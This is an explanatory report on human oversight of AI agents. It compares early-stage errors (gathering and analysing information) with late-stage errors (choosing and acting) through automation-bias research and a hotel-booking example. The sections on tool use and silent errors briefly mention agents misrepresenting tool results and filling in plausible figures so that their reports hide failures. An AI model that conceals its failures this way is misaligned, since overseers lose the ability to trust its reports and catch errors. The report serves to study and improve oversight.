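# Whether errors in an AI agent's information gathering are harder to oversee than errors in its choice of action

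## The four stages of automation and what they mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search, files and a browser. When someone asks it to plan a trip or reconcile a set of invoices, it gathers information, interprets it, decides what to do and acts. A person usually stays responsible for noticing and correcting its errors. This overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished but also has to check the agent's work. This double role is central to the argument Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents wear down human oversight.

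An AI agent can gather the wrong information, or misread it, and then act sensibly on a false picture of the world. It can also understand the situation correctly and still choose a bad action. Whether the first kind of error is harder to oversee affects where designers should put checks and what they should show overseers. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked a similar question about cockpits, control rooms and hospital wards for more than forty years, and most of the useful terms come from their work.

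### Stages, levels and degree of automation

The standard model comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They developed it to help designers decide which functions to automate and to what extent, on the premise that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The model divides automation into four stages. Information acquisition is finding, sensing, selecting and filtering information. Information analysis is combining that information into an assessment, summary or prediction. Decision selection is choosing or recommending what to do, and action implementation is carrying it out.

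Medical devices and software can automate each stage. A bedside monitor that alerts staff to abnormal symptoms automates acquisition. Software that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis automates analysis, a program that recommends a treatment automates decision selection, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug automates implementation.

Each stage can be automated to any level, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the levels can differ between stages. One hospital might let software make the diagnosis and leave the treatment to a physician, while another does the reverse. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, illustrates the levels with a collision-avoidance aid for pilots. At a low level of support for assessing the situation, the aid displays all nearby aircraft. At a high level, it hides all but the one most likely to be a threat.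 At a low level of support for deciding what to do, it offers options, such as climbing or turning left. At a high level, it commands a climb and sometimes flies it.

Stages and levels together give the degree of automation, a ranking of how much the machine does. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it works at a higher level within a stage or if its automation extends to a later stage. The ranking is ordinal, so it doesn't measure how far apart two systems are, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. For example, an aid that cuts the traffic display down to one aircraft has a higher level of automation, while an aid that shows everything and suggests a few manoeuvres reaches a later stage, and the model has no rule for weighing level against stage. Wickens uses the image of lumberjacks, for whom a taller tree falls harder, to describe a pattern that he and others report across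 experiments, in which a higher degree of automation helps more while it works and hurts more when it fails.

The level of automation is just as adjustable in an AI agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around the model, treats autonomy as a setting that operators can vary by task, tool and organisational policy. Some systems pause for approval before each consequential action. Others act first and show the result for review, or run until something like an irreversible operation or low confidence triggers a halt. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also presents autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, and grades it on five levels.

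A single grade hides differences in automation between the four stages. An agent that must ask before it pays for anything may still search, read and discard sources with nobody watching. It then has a modest level of automation in implementation and the highest level in acquisition. Requiring approval for consequential actions will tend to produce this difference, because reading a web page rarely counts as consequential.

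### An agent that books a hotel

Suppose an organiser tells an agent to book the cheapest suitable hotel for 40 people, who each need their own room for two nights. Three hotels near the venue qualify. The Canal charges $115 per room per night and the Station $120, both including tax. The Park advertises $110, but a 15 per cent tax brings that to $126.50, so the agent should book the Canal.

| Stage | What the agent should do | An error | Result |
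|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Find the suitable hotels and their current prices | It reads last year's price list for the Park, which gives $95 before tax | Books the Park, $920 too dear |
| Information acquisition | As above | Its search misses the Canal | Books the Station, $400 too dear |
| Information analysis | Add taxes and compare totals | It leaves out the Park's tax | Books the Park, $920 too dear |
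| Decision selection | Choose the cheapest | It picks the Park from a correct table | Books the Park, $920 too dear |
| Action implementation | Book the chosen hotel for the right dates | It enters the wrong week | Books the Canal, with no rooms when the group arrives |

Three different errors put the group in the Park at the same excess cost and with the same invoice, so this report sorts errors by where they originate. An early-stage error arises in acquisition or analysis, whatever it goes on to cause. A late-stage error arises in decision selection or implementation although the information was adequate. When the agent used last year's price list, it compared and chose correctly, and its only error was in what it had read. Sorting by outcome would class that failure as a bad choice, along with the other two.

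The model describes the stages as a sequence, but an agent rarely follows them in order. It searches, reads the results, finds too little, searches again, starts a booking, learns from the booking page that the rate is no longer available, and goes back to searching. Each pass involves small decisions about which words to search for, which results to open and when to stop. If the agent missed the Canal because it stopped after one page of results, it is more useful to count that as an acquisition error, though one could also fairly call it a bad decision. Selecting and filtering are part of acquisition by definition, and stopping early determined what the agent knew, not yet what it booked.

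Tool use makes the stages even harder to tell apart. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents inventing tools that do not exist, calling real ones with incorrect parameters, and misrepresenting the results. Entering the wrong date in a hotel's search form is an acquisition error, because it returns prices for the wrong week, but entering it in the booking form is an implementation error. If the site returns the right price and the agent writes down a different one, the error falls somewhere between acquisition and analysis, and classifying it requires checking the trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls, observations and stated reasons.

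Some systems also split the work among several models, with one planning, another executing and another evaluating. If the model that runs the searches makes a mistake, the planner receives bad information. The stage an error belongs to therefore depends on whose task one is describing, and it makes sense to use the task the overseer cares about, which here is the booking. This convention makes the stages usable for agents, though the four-stage model was designed for conventional automation and may not fit generative AI in other respects.

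### Breakdowns and silent errors

Automation can fail by stopping or by carrying on, and the two demand quite different things of a person. In a breakdown, the automation stops and the person must take over. For example, if a booking site blocks the agent, the agent reports that it cannot continue, and the organiser has to find a hotel by hand. Nobody has to detect the failure, because the agent reports it. The relevant measure is return-to-manual performance, which is how well a person does a task by hand after the automation that did it has stopped working.

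In a silent error, the automation keeps running but produces wrong output. All the hotel errors above are silent if the agent finishes and reports success. The organiser's skill at booking hotels helps only once they suspect an error. Experiments on older automation often measured recovery from breakdowns, so their results do not transfer directly to an agent that makes the wrong booking and reports success.

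Agents can also turn a breakdown into a silent error. If a price lookup fails and the model supplies a plausible figure, the organiser receives a complete table instead of an error message. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on agents whose reports conceal failures in this way.

### How automation changes the person watching it

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to follow. Wickens links its loss to higher degrees of automation, which lead people to look less at the process the machine is handling and to understand less of what the machine is doing. An organiser who receives a finished booking may not know that tax was an issue, because they did not compare the hotels themselves and see that the Park quotes its prices before tax.

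People in that position are out of the loop, meaning they no longer take an active part in the work. When the automation fails, they may not notice, may not understand what has gone wrong, or may have lost the skill to fix it. Wickens attributes some of this to memory, because people remember what they did themselves better than what a machine did for them. He adds that people tend to handle the first failure worst because they don't expect it.

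Complacency is narrower, and refers to the failure to monitor a system that has been reliable so far. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An organiser who leaves the hotel to an agent in order to deal with the caterer has created those conditions. Frequent requests for permission do not necessarily help. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

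Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence from other sources. Both terms describe the person's mistake, not the machine's. If the agent overlooks the Canal and the organiser does not notice, the organiser has made an omission error. If the agent recommends the Park and the organiser approves it with the Park's current prices open in another window, the organiser has made a commission error.

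Skitka tested both with 80 students on a simplified flight task. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, reported waypoints on a map and watched a set of gauges through 100 events. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent of them obeyed all six.

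Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain this very well. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, and the students remembered this afterwards. On average they underestimated the aid, judging its instructions to be about 82 per cent correct when the true figure was 94. They also gave more correct responses overall than the students without the aid, 88.67 against 83.68, so it was worth having despite the errors it induced. Novices who are operating a joystick and have ten seconds to respond to a gauge are in a very different position from someone reading an agent's report at a desk, but the experiment shows that people can know which source is more reliable and still follow the other.

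### Three questions that often run together

Claims about which errors are harder to oversee tend to mix up three questions: which stages the automation performs, which stage the error arises in, and whether the overseer can get evidence that does not come through the automation.

An experiment that Wickens describes compared automation that supports assessment of the situation with automation that takes over decision and action. People steered a simulated NASA robot arm towards a target. They either steered by hand, guided by an orange line on the display that showed the correct path, or used an autopilot that followed the line for them. They had several hours of practice and then six runs with correct coordinates. On the seventh run, the experimenters supplied wrong coordinates, which sent the path into a table, and a warning of nearby hazards failed at the same time. The autopilot had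 given the best performance in routine runs, but it gave the worst on the seventh. The guide line had also helped in routine runs, and it did little harm when it was wrong.

All three conditions contained the same information error, a set of bad coordinates, and differed only in how much work the machine did with them. The result is therefore evidence about which stages to automate. If anything, it shows that an information error becomes more dangerous once a machine also acts on it. It does not show that wrong decisions are harder to catch than wrong information, although "late-stage automation fails worse" could be read that way.

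*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some errors can be caught only with evidence from outside the record being checked. The paper is about whether an AI system has drifted from its authorised goal, but the reasoning is general. If two runs leave exactly the same record but differ in the fact at issue, a checker who reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, and so gets one of them wrong. Adding more checkers who read the same record doesn't help. For example, a bibliography entry with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, and only a search of the literature can settle it. The paper cites a finding that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 referred to a work that does not exist.

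Last year's price list can work in the same way. If the page has no date, the trace shows the agent opening the Park's own website and copying $95 correctly, just as it would if the price were current. A reviewer would have to look outside the trace to find the error, for example by calling the hotel. But if the agent wrongly picks the Park from a correct table, the reviewer can see the mistake from the table alone.

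Whether an error is visible in the trace doesn't depend simply on whether it happened at an early or late stage. The organiser can see from the trace that a price list is out of date if it has last year's date at the foot, and can spot the missing tax if the trace includes the page that mentions it. But a booking for the wrong week may leave no sign in the trace if the agent logged the dates it intended and submitted the form with different ones. The organiser would then need the hotel's confirmation to find the error.

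Mitchell and colleagues argue that keeping a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". Access to independent information is not enough, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid and still followed its wrong instructions about two times in three. An organiser who would have to ring three hotels to check one table has more reason than the students did to skip the check.

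## Theoretical reasons why early or late errors could be harder to catch

The main argument that early errors are harder to catch is that an overseer has to judge an AI agent's decision against information that comes mostly from the agent itself. If that information is false, a wrong decision can look right. On the other hand, people who still choose the action themselves may stay more alert to the situation, and a wrong action may be impossible to undo.

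### When the evidence comes from the agent

The agent that reads last year's price list for the Park finds $95, adds the 15 per cent tax and enters $109.25 in its table, next to $115 for the Canal and $120 for the Station. It recommends the Park. An organiser who compares the recommendation with the table will find that the Park is the cheapest hotel listed, and one who also redoes the tax calculation will find no mistake, so both will become more confident in the wrong hotel.

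The organiser lacks independent evidence, meaning evidence that does not come through the agent. As with Li and colleagues' identical records, studying the table for longer cannot help, so the organiser has to open the price list.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because a missing item has no entry to check. If the agent's search misses the Canal, its table lists the Park at $126.50 and the Station at $120, and it recommends the Station. Both prices are correct, so checking them against the hotels' websites would reveal no error. The organiser would discover the Canal only by repeating the search or already knowing the area, and has no particular reason to suspect a hotel is missing.

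Skitka's flight task gives some reason for caution about this, because her students coped better when their aid failed to announce an event than when it gave a wrong instruction. But they had gauges and a map that showed every unannounced event, and watching these was part of their job. An organiser has no similar display of the hotels that the agent did not find.

A false input also spreads to everything that depends on it. Once the agent has recorded $109.25, its comparison, recommendation, forecast of $8,740 for the whole group and note to the finance office will all be consistent because they use that figure. The first sign of trouble may come several steps later, perhaps in the hotel's invoice. Until then, the organiser may take the consistency as confirmation. If the agent makes its only mistake at the final choice, the documents it has already produced will contradict that choice.

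### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they share a source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to show how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1 per cent of patients. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if the AI system's flag only repeats the doctor's, the chance is still 6.5 per cent, and a doctor who counts it as a second opinion will be far too confident.

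In their general model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from prior knowledge, some information of their own and a signal from an AI system. The person's information and the AI's signal are each averages of small pieces of evidence from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Let *p*, *h* and *a* be the precision of the prior knowledge, the person's information and the AI's signal, where precision is one divided by the variance, and let *T* be their sum. Someone who ignores the overlap then has an expected squared error of

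1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The first term is the error the person would have if the two sources really were independent. The second is the error added by overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. Without the AI, the person's expected squared error is 1/(*p* + *h*).

Suppose all three precisions equal 1. The person alone has an expected squared error of 0.50, and an independent AI signal reduces it to 0.33. If the AI has only the evidence the person already has, λ is 1 and the error rises to 0.56, although the person believes it has fallen to 0.33. Amin and colleagues show that whenever the overlap is more than one half, a sufficiently weak AI makes such a person less accurate than they are alone.

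An organiser who knows the hotels only through the agent's table is an extreme case of this model, because the recommendation adds no information to the table. With the same precisions, a $15 error in the shared price moves the organiser's estimate by $10. Someone who recognised the overlap would count the price only once, but their estimate would still move by $7.50. Correlation neglect therefore makes an early error worse, but even an ideal reasoner would miss the error, because comparing two copies of a price cannot show that it is false.

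There is some evidence that experts make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They scored the assessments against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' assessments on average. The assessments improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

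In the model that best fitted these results, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, though both drew on the same image. Underweighting alone could not have caused the harm, since Agarwal and colleagues show that a person with only that bias would always benefit from the AI. The radiologists did improve when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. This fits the broader argument that evidence from another source is more useful than a second reading of the same evidence.

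A follow-up to the Bayesian model weakens the claim about neglect. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated a person's awareness of overlap from their trust in the AI. They estimated both from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, then answered again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both older models. The estimates rule out complete neglect of the overlap, but they are too imprecise to show how much the workers allowed for it. The workers also gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would have given it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports underweighting, in a different experiment on AI advice.

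Low trust limits the damage from double counting. At the level of trust Kong and colleagues measured, even someone who ignored overlap completely could lose accuracy from the AI's advice only if the overlap exceeded about 0.86. In ChatBench, the overlap was about 0.13 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-4o. For an organiser relying on the agent's table, the overlap is well above 0.86, and the organiser may lack the distrust that would limit the damage. The ChatBench workers had already answered the question and the radiologists could read the X-ray, so they had their own views to hold on to, while an organiser who has not looked at any hotels has none.

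ChatBench also shows that people can find some errors without a separate source. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI's using only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. For Llama, the rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the real workers, which Kong and colleagues attribute to the workers' ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. An overseer's existing knowledge is therefore also independent evidence, and an organiser who has stayed at the Park may well doubt a price of $95.

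### Staying involved in the decision

The opposing case starts with the memory advantage that Wickens describes for people who do a task themselves. Psychologists have studied a simple form of this advantage called the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. In the original experiments, described in *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave some students cards with a word and an initial letter, such as "rapid" and "f", and asked them to supply a synonym. Others read "rapid" and "fast" together. Those who supplied the second word were better at recognising it later. A meta-analysis of 86 studies, *The generation effect* (2007), found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations.

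NASA training slides apply this effect to operators of automation, who no longer respond actively themselves. By the same reasoning, the person who has to deal with an agent's errors stays attentive if the agent only gathers information, but has largely stopped thinking about the problem if the agent also makes the decision.

The memory experiments give this argument limited support. In another of Slamecka and Graf's experiments, students who generated a word recognised that word better, but they were no better at recognising the cue they had generated it from. An organiser who chooses the Park might likewise remember the choice and forget the price it was based on. *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint* (McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 126 articles and found that generating an item raised memory for it by about 12 percentage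 points, but memory for the details around it by only about 3.

McCurdy and colleagues also found that people remembered more when they had more freedom in what they generated. Someone choosing from three hotels that an agent has already listed has little of that freedom. Most of these experiments tested memory for words, which is very different from understanding a situation well enough to notice that something is wrong with it.

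Involvement may also help for reasons other than memory. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer simulation of people working with automation. The simulation reproduces both the decline in their monitoring and the finding that returning control to them at intervals counteracts it. This suggests that an organiser who occasionally books a hotel by hand might supervise the agent better on other days.

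The generation effect is mainly relevant to which stages to automate, and only indirectly to where an error arises. An organiser who makes the choice personally can still base it on a table containing false information. Being more closely involved helps the organiser notice an early error only if they know, or come across, something that conflicts with it.

### Time to correct an error and the cost of missing it

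False information usually does no harm until someone acts on it. The agent that read the old price list may see the current price on a booking page before it pays, or the organiser may mention the Park to a colleague who knows what it charges. Either could correct the error before it does any harm. A late error leaves less time for correction. If the agent enters the wrong week and pays a non-refundable rate, noticing a minute later does not help much.

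The chance of catching an error is the product of three probabilities:

chance of checking × chance that the evidence contradicts the output × chance of noticing

Suppose the agent must show the organiser an approval screen before it pays. In one task it has chosen the Canal but entered the wrong week. The screen shows the dates, so the organiser can spot the mistake. In another it has used last year's price for the Park. The screen shows that same price, so the organiser can find the mistake only by checking the price list. The probabilities, error rates and harms below are illustrative, not measured.

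| | Late error: wrong week, visible on the approval screen | Early error: old price, visible only in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of checking | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the evidence contradicts the output | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Chance of noticing | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| **Chance of catching the error** | **0.68** | **0.14** |
| Share of tasks with such an error | 5% | 10% |
| Harm if missed | 1,000 | 100 |
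| **Expected loss per task** | **15.8** | **8.6** |

Most of the difference in the chance of catching the error comes from the first row. The approval screen appears automatically, while the organiser has to make a separate effort to open the source. If the organiser checks the old price against the agent's table instead of the source, the chance that the evidence contradicts the output is zero, so they cannot catch the error however carefully they read.

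If the two errors were equally common and equally harmful, the early one would cause 2.7 times the expected loss. In this example, though, the late error is ten times as harmful. Booking the Park costs $920 too much, while a non-refundable booking at the Canal for the wrong week wastes $9,200, and the harms of 100 and 1,000 in the table keep that ratio. The expected loss is the error rate times the chance of missing the error times the harm, which is 0.10 × 0.856 × 100 = 8.6 for the early error and 0.05 × 0.316 × 1,000 = 15.8 for the late error. The late error therefore causes a larger expected loss even though it is much easier to catch, and with these rates it would do so whenever it was more than about 5.4 times as harmful as the early error.

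This affects where extra checking is worthwhile. If the organiser checked every approval screen instead of 80 per cent of them, the expected loss from late errors would fall from 15.8 to 7.3. Opening the source in 80 per cent of tasks instead of 20 per cent would be a much larger change in behaviour, but it would only reduce the expected loss from early errors from 8.6 to 4.2.

In the table, the organiser has only one chance to catch each error, so the table may understate how often people correct early errors in time. With three independent chances, each as good as the one in the table, the organiser would catch the old price 37 per cent of the time. Looking at the same approval screen three times would not have that effect, because the screen shows the old price every time.

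### What each argument predicts

If catching early errors depends on having independent evidence, overseers who see only an agent's output should miss most early errors outside their own knowledge, even with plenty of time and a strong incentive to find them. Access to the agent's sources should help a great deal with false information, but much less with bad choices that are already visible in the output. It should also help little with omissions, because the sources show only what the agent found. The argument would be much weaker if overseers without access to the sources caught false information about as often as bad choices.

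Correlation neglect should make overseers more certain as more of the agent's steps or reports agree, even when all of them depend on one source. Pointing out the shared source should make them less certain. The ChatBench results suggest that the effect will be partial, and weaker among people who have formed their own view first.

The generation effect predicts that people who choose for themselves will notice more problems and recover better than people who approve an agent's choice, when both have the same false information. If both groups miss the false information equally often, staying involved in the decision offers little protection against early errors.

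The argument from irreversibility implies that the most harmful incidents will involve actions that nobody could undo, including some that began with false information. It doesn't imply anything about how often people notice an error. If early errors are easier to correct in time, people should also catch more of them when the agent or the overseer encounters new outside evidence before the action, and extra steps that only reuse the agent's notes should make no difference.

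## Laboratory experiments comparing information aids with decision aids

Since 1990, researchers have run experiments in which some people get an information aid, which describes a situation, and others get a decision aid, which also recommends or carries out an action. The aid is wrong at some point. People often did worse with a wrong decision aid than with a wrong information aid. But in the experiment that recorded most closely what people checked, the type of aid made no clear difference to whether they caught the mistake. The results are also easy to misread, because the mistake was often an error at an early stage, whichever aid people had.

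### Ice on the wing or the tail

Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. Pilots recover from the two kinds of stall in nearly opposite ways, lowering the nose if the wing has stalled and raising it if the tailplane has. A pilot who is wrong about where the ice is may therefore make things worse by correctly carrying out the recovery for the other kind of stall.

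Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two icing aids with 27 pilots. Nine had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing what to do about it, and nine had neither. According to Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the icing system, each pilot flew 20 approaches in a motion simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The aids were right 70 per cent of the time.

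Pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent when the aid was right and 89 per cent when it was wrong. At 70 per cent reliability, the stall rate with the aid averages 39 per cent, so by this measure the pilots would have been better off without it. If the rates stayed the same at other levels of reliability, an aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the stall rate without one.

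These figures don't separate the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder found that pilots given wrong information did worse than unaided pilots with either display, but the drop in performance was particularly large with the command display. It was also large when the pilots did not know the icing condition well, which fits the idea that existing knowledge works as independent evidence. They recommend status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may still be better when a pilot has to respond immediately.

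A wrong status display is an early-stage error because it shows the wrong location for the ice. A wrong command is a bad recommendation, but if the system has misdiagnosed the ice, the command results from that same error. On that reading, the experiment compared two ways of presenting one mistake, as if one organiser received the hotel table with last year's price in it and another received only the advice to book the Park.

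Accounts differ on whether the pilots with the command display could also see the diagnosis. Bragg and colleagues describe the display as giving only the recommended response, while Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe it as giving both. If the pilots saw only the recommendation, they had less to check, and some of the extra harm may have come from the missing diagnosis rather than the recommendation.

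The pilots did have evidence independent of the aid. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that real icing causes, and Manzey and colleagues note that pilots followed the wrong aid even when these sensations contradicted it. But the sensations were brief and had to be interpreted under time pressure, and most pilots do not normally rely on them. In a survey of 386 regional airline pilots for the same project, 93 per cent said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. Pilots cannot always see the tailplane, however.

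### Air defence, artillery and submarines

Crocoll and Coury had made a similar comparison in 1990 with a simulated air-defence task, in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants received the aircraft's status, some received a recommendation and some received both. When the aid was wrong, performance declined least among those who had received only the status.

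Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task*, varied the aid's reliability as well as its stage. Eighteen participants matched friendly artillery units to enemy targets. One aid organised information about the possible pairings, and three others went progressively further towards choosing one. A map of the units stayed on the screen, so participants could check the aid against it, though they had little time to do so. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, every aid improved performance when it was right, and wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best option.

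The difference between information and decision aids depended on how reliable the aid usually was. When the aids were right most of the time, wrong advice did more harm with the decision aids than with the information aid. When they were less reliable, both kinds did harm. An information aid can therefore lose its advantage if it is wrong often enough, so the experiment doesn't show that information aids are inherently safe.

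In *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore et al., 2020), students tracked nearby vessels from a simulated submarine. The low degree of automation gathered and analysed information, and the high degree recommended decisions. The low degree helped only moderately, and it reduced students' situation awareness and their performance on tasks that were not automated. The high degree helped more and reduced workload, and it lowered situation awareness no more than the low degree did. When the high-degree automation unexpectedly began to give wrong advice late in the session, students returned to their manual level of performance.

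These students were no better informed when the decision was left to them. Similarly, an organiser who chooses a hotel from an agent's table may know little more about the hotels than one who approves the agent's recommendation.

### A wrong diagnosis in process control

Manzey and colleagues recorded what people checked as well as what they decided. They simulated the life-support system of a space capsule, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits automatically. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm came on. The participant had to identify the fault and order the right repair, then control the affected system by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they always had to divide their attention between the main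 task and these others.

The participants were 56 engineering students, in four groups of 14. They spent a 4.5-hour session learning the system and passed a test on it before the experiment began.

| Group | What the aid did | What the student did |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | Diagnosed the fault, planned the response and carried it out |
| Information analysis | Gave a diagnosis | Planned the response and carried it out |
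| Decision selection | Gave a diagnosis and a list of actions | Carried out the actions |
| Action implementation | Gave a diagnosis and a list of actions, then carried them out | Confirmed the plan |

Students could always check the raw data by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then showed its value for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses. The most complex faults also required the student to operate a control and watch the effect. The experimenters told students with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

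The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the nineteenth. Six of the 14 students in the information analysis group followed the wrong diagnosis, as did 7 of 14 in the decision selection group and 5 of 14 in the action implementation group. In total, the aid misled 18 of 42 students about a fault that 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified correctly.

All three aided groups faced the same early-stage error, a false diagnosis, and differed only in how much the machine did after the diagnosis. The number of students who accepted the false diagnosis did not differ statistically significantly between these groups, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in error rates runs from 43 percentage points lower in the action-implementation group than in the information-analysis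 group to 29 points higher.

The Berlin laboratory got a similar result when it tested the least and most automated of these aids on 32 more engineering students. Each student worked one session by day and one at night, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid made its first mistake at the end of the second session, which was by day for half of the students and at night for the rest. Seven of the 16 students who had that session by day accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 who had it at night. The type of aid again made no clear difference.

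The tired students checked more, looking at 97 per cent of the necessary readings at night against 92 per cent by day. They may have been compensating for their tiredness, and the extra care slowed their responses on one of the secondary tasks. The result suggests that how easily people catch the same early error depends on how carefully they are working.

Experience of failure had a similarly large effect. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 88 students used only the most automated aid. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen it fail during the session accepted the diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. Students who had seen the early failure took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their trust in the aid, but they kept checking 97 per cent of the necessary readings throughout, compared with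 92 per cent for the others.

### Checking without noticing

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings clearly contradicted it. The other 7 had skipped at least one necessary reading.

While the aid was right, the students who caught the error and those who missed it spent about the same time looking at each reading. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down, and the others continued at their usual pace.

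In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. The other five had checked everything, but four of them could not correctly report the readings they had just opened. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

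Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It differs from knowingly preferring the aid to better evidence, and it needs a different remedy. Telling people that the readings are more reliable than the aid will not help much if they have not taken in the readings.

In the first experiment, trained students looking at unambiguous evidence noticed the error after a full check at most 69 per cent of the time. Twenty-four students did not follow the wrong diagnosis. Even if all of them had opened every necessary reading, 35 students would have made a full check, and 11 of those would have missed the error. The same calculation for the second experiment gives at most 94 per cent, but half of those students had already seen the aid fail.

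Opening the Park's price list is therefore only part of an organiser's check. A record that they opened the page before approving the booking would not show whether they read the price or noticed that the date at the foot was last year's.

### The cost and speed of checking

The type of aid did not clearly change how many students accepted the false diagnosis, but it did change how they worked while the aid was right. Students with the most automated aid accepted its diagnoses after an average of 20.9 seconds, compared with about 28 seconds for the other two aided groups. All three aids provided the same diagnostic help, so the faster responses must have come from what followed the diagnosis.

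Checking also declined as it became more laborious. Students opened 97.6 per cent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and completed 91.1 per cent of the necessary steps for the most complex. Most of the difference between the aids appeared in those complex faults. Students with the most automated aid usually opened the readings but tended to leave out the control actions needed to rule out another diagnosis. They were the only students who never had to operate the controls during a repair, and they seem to have carried the habit of not using them over into their checking.

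Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that found the opposite pattern with nearly the same task. People using the most automated aid, which carried out its plan unless they vetoed it, spent more time checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out the actions themselves. Timing may explain the difference. The aid allowed a fixed period for a veto, so people gained nothing by deciding early, whereas in the later experiment, clicking to confirm started the repair sooner.

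The two experiments automated equally late stages of the task but gave participants different incentives to check the automation. An agent that books a hotel as soon as the organiser clicks "approve" resembles the later experiment, and one that always waits ten minutes before booking resembles the earlier one. Manzey and colleagues caution that the difference in time pressure, along with strong practice effects, makes the earlier result hard to interpret.

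### Taking over after a failure

The stage of automation had a clearer effect on how well students performed without the aids, which the experimenters removed in the last part of the first process-control experiment. Students who had used the two less automated aids kept oxygen within its limits better than they had at the start, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than they had at the start. None of the groups lost the ability to diagnose faults, and on average they had become faster at it.

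People seem to have missed practice mainly in the tasks the machine had taken over. This finding concerns breakdowns and provides little evidence about silent errors.

The distinction is less clear in work on robotic arms. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people control a simulated arm in space, with automation that recommended camera views and helped steer. In some runs, either the steering automation or the hazard-avoidance automation failed. As the stage of automation increased, performance improved and workload fell in routine runs, but the consequences of failures became severe. Participants could watch the arm through its cameras, so they could see some of what it was doing without relying on the steering automation.

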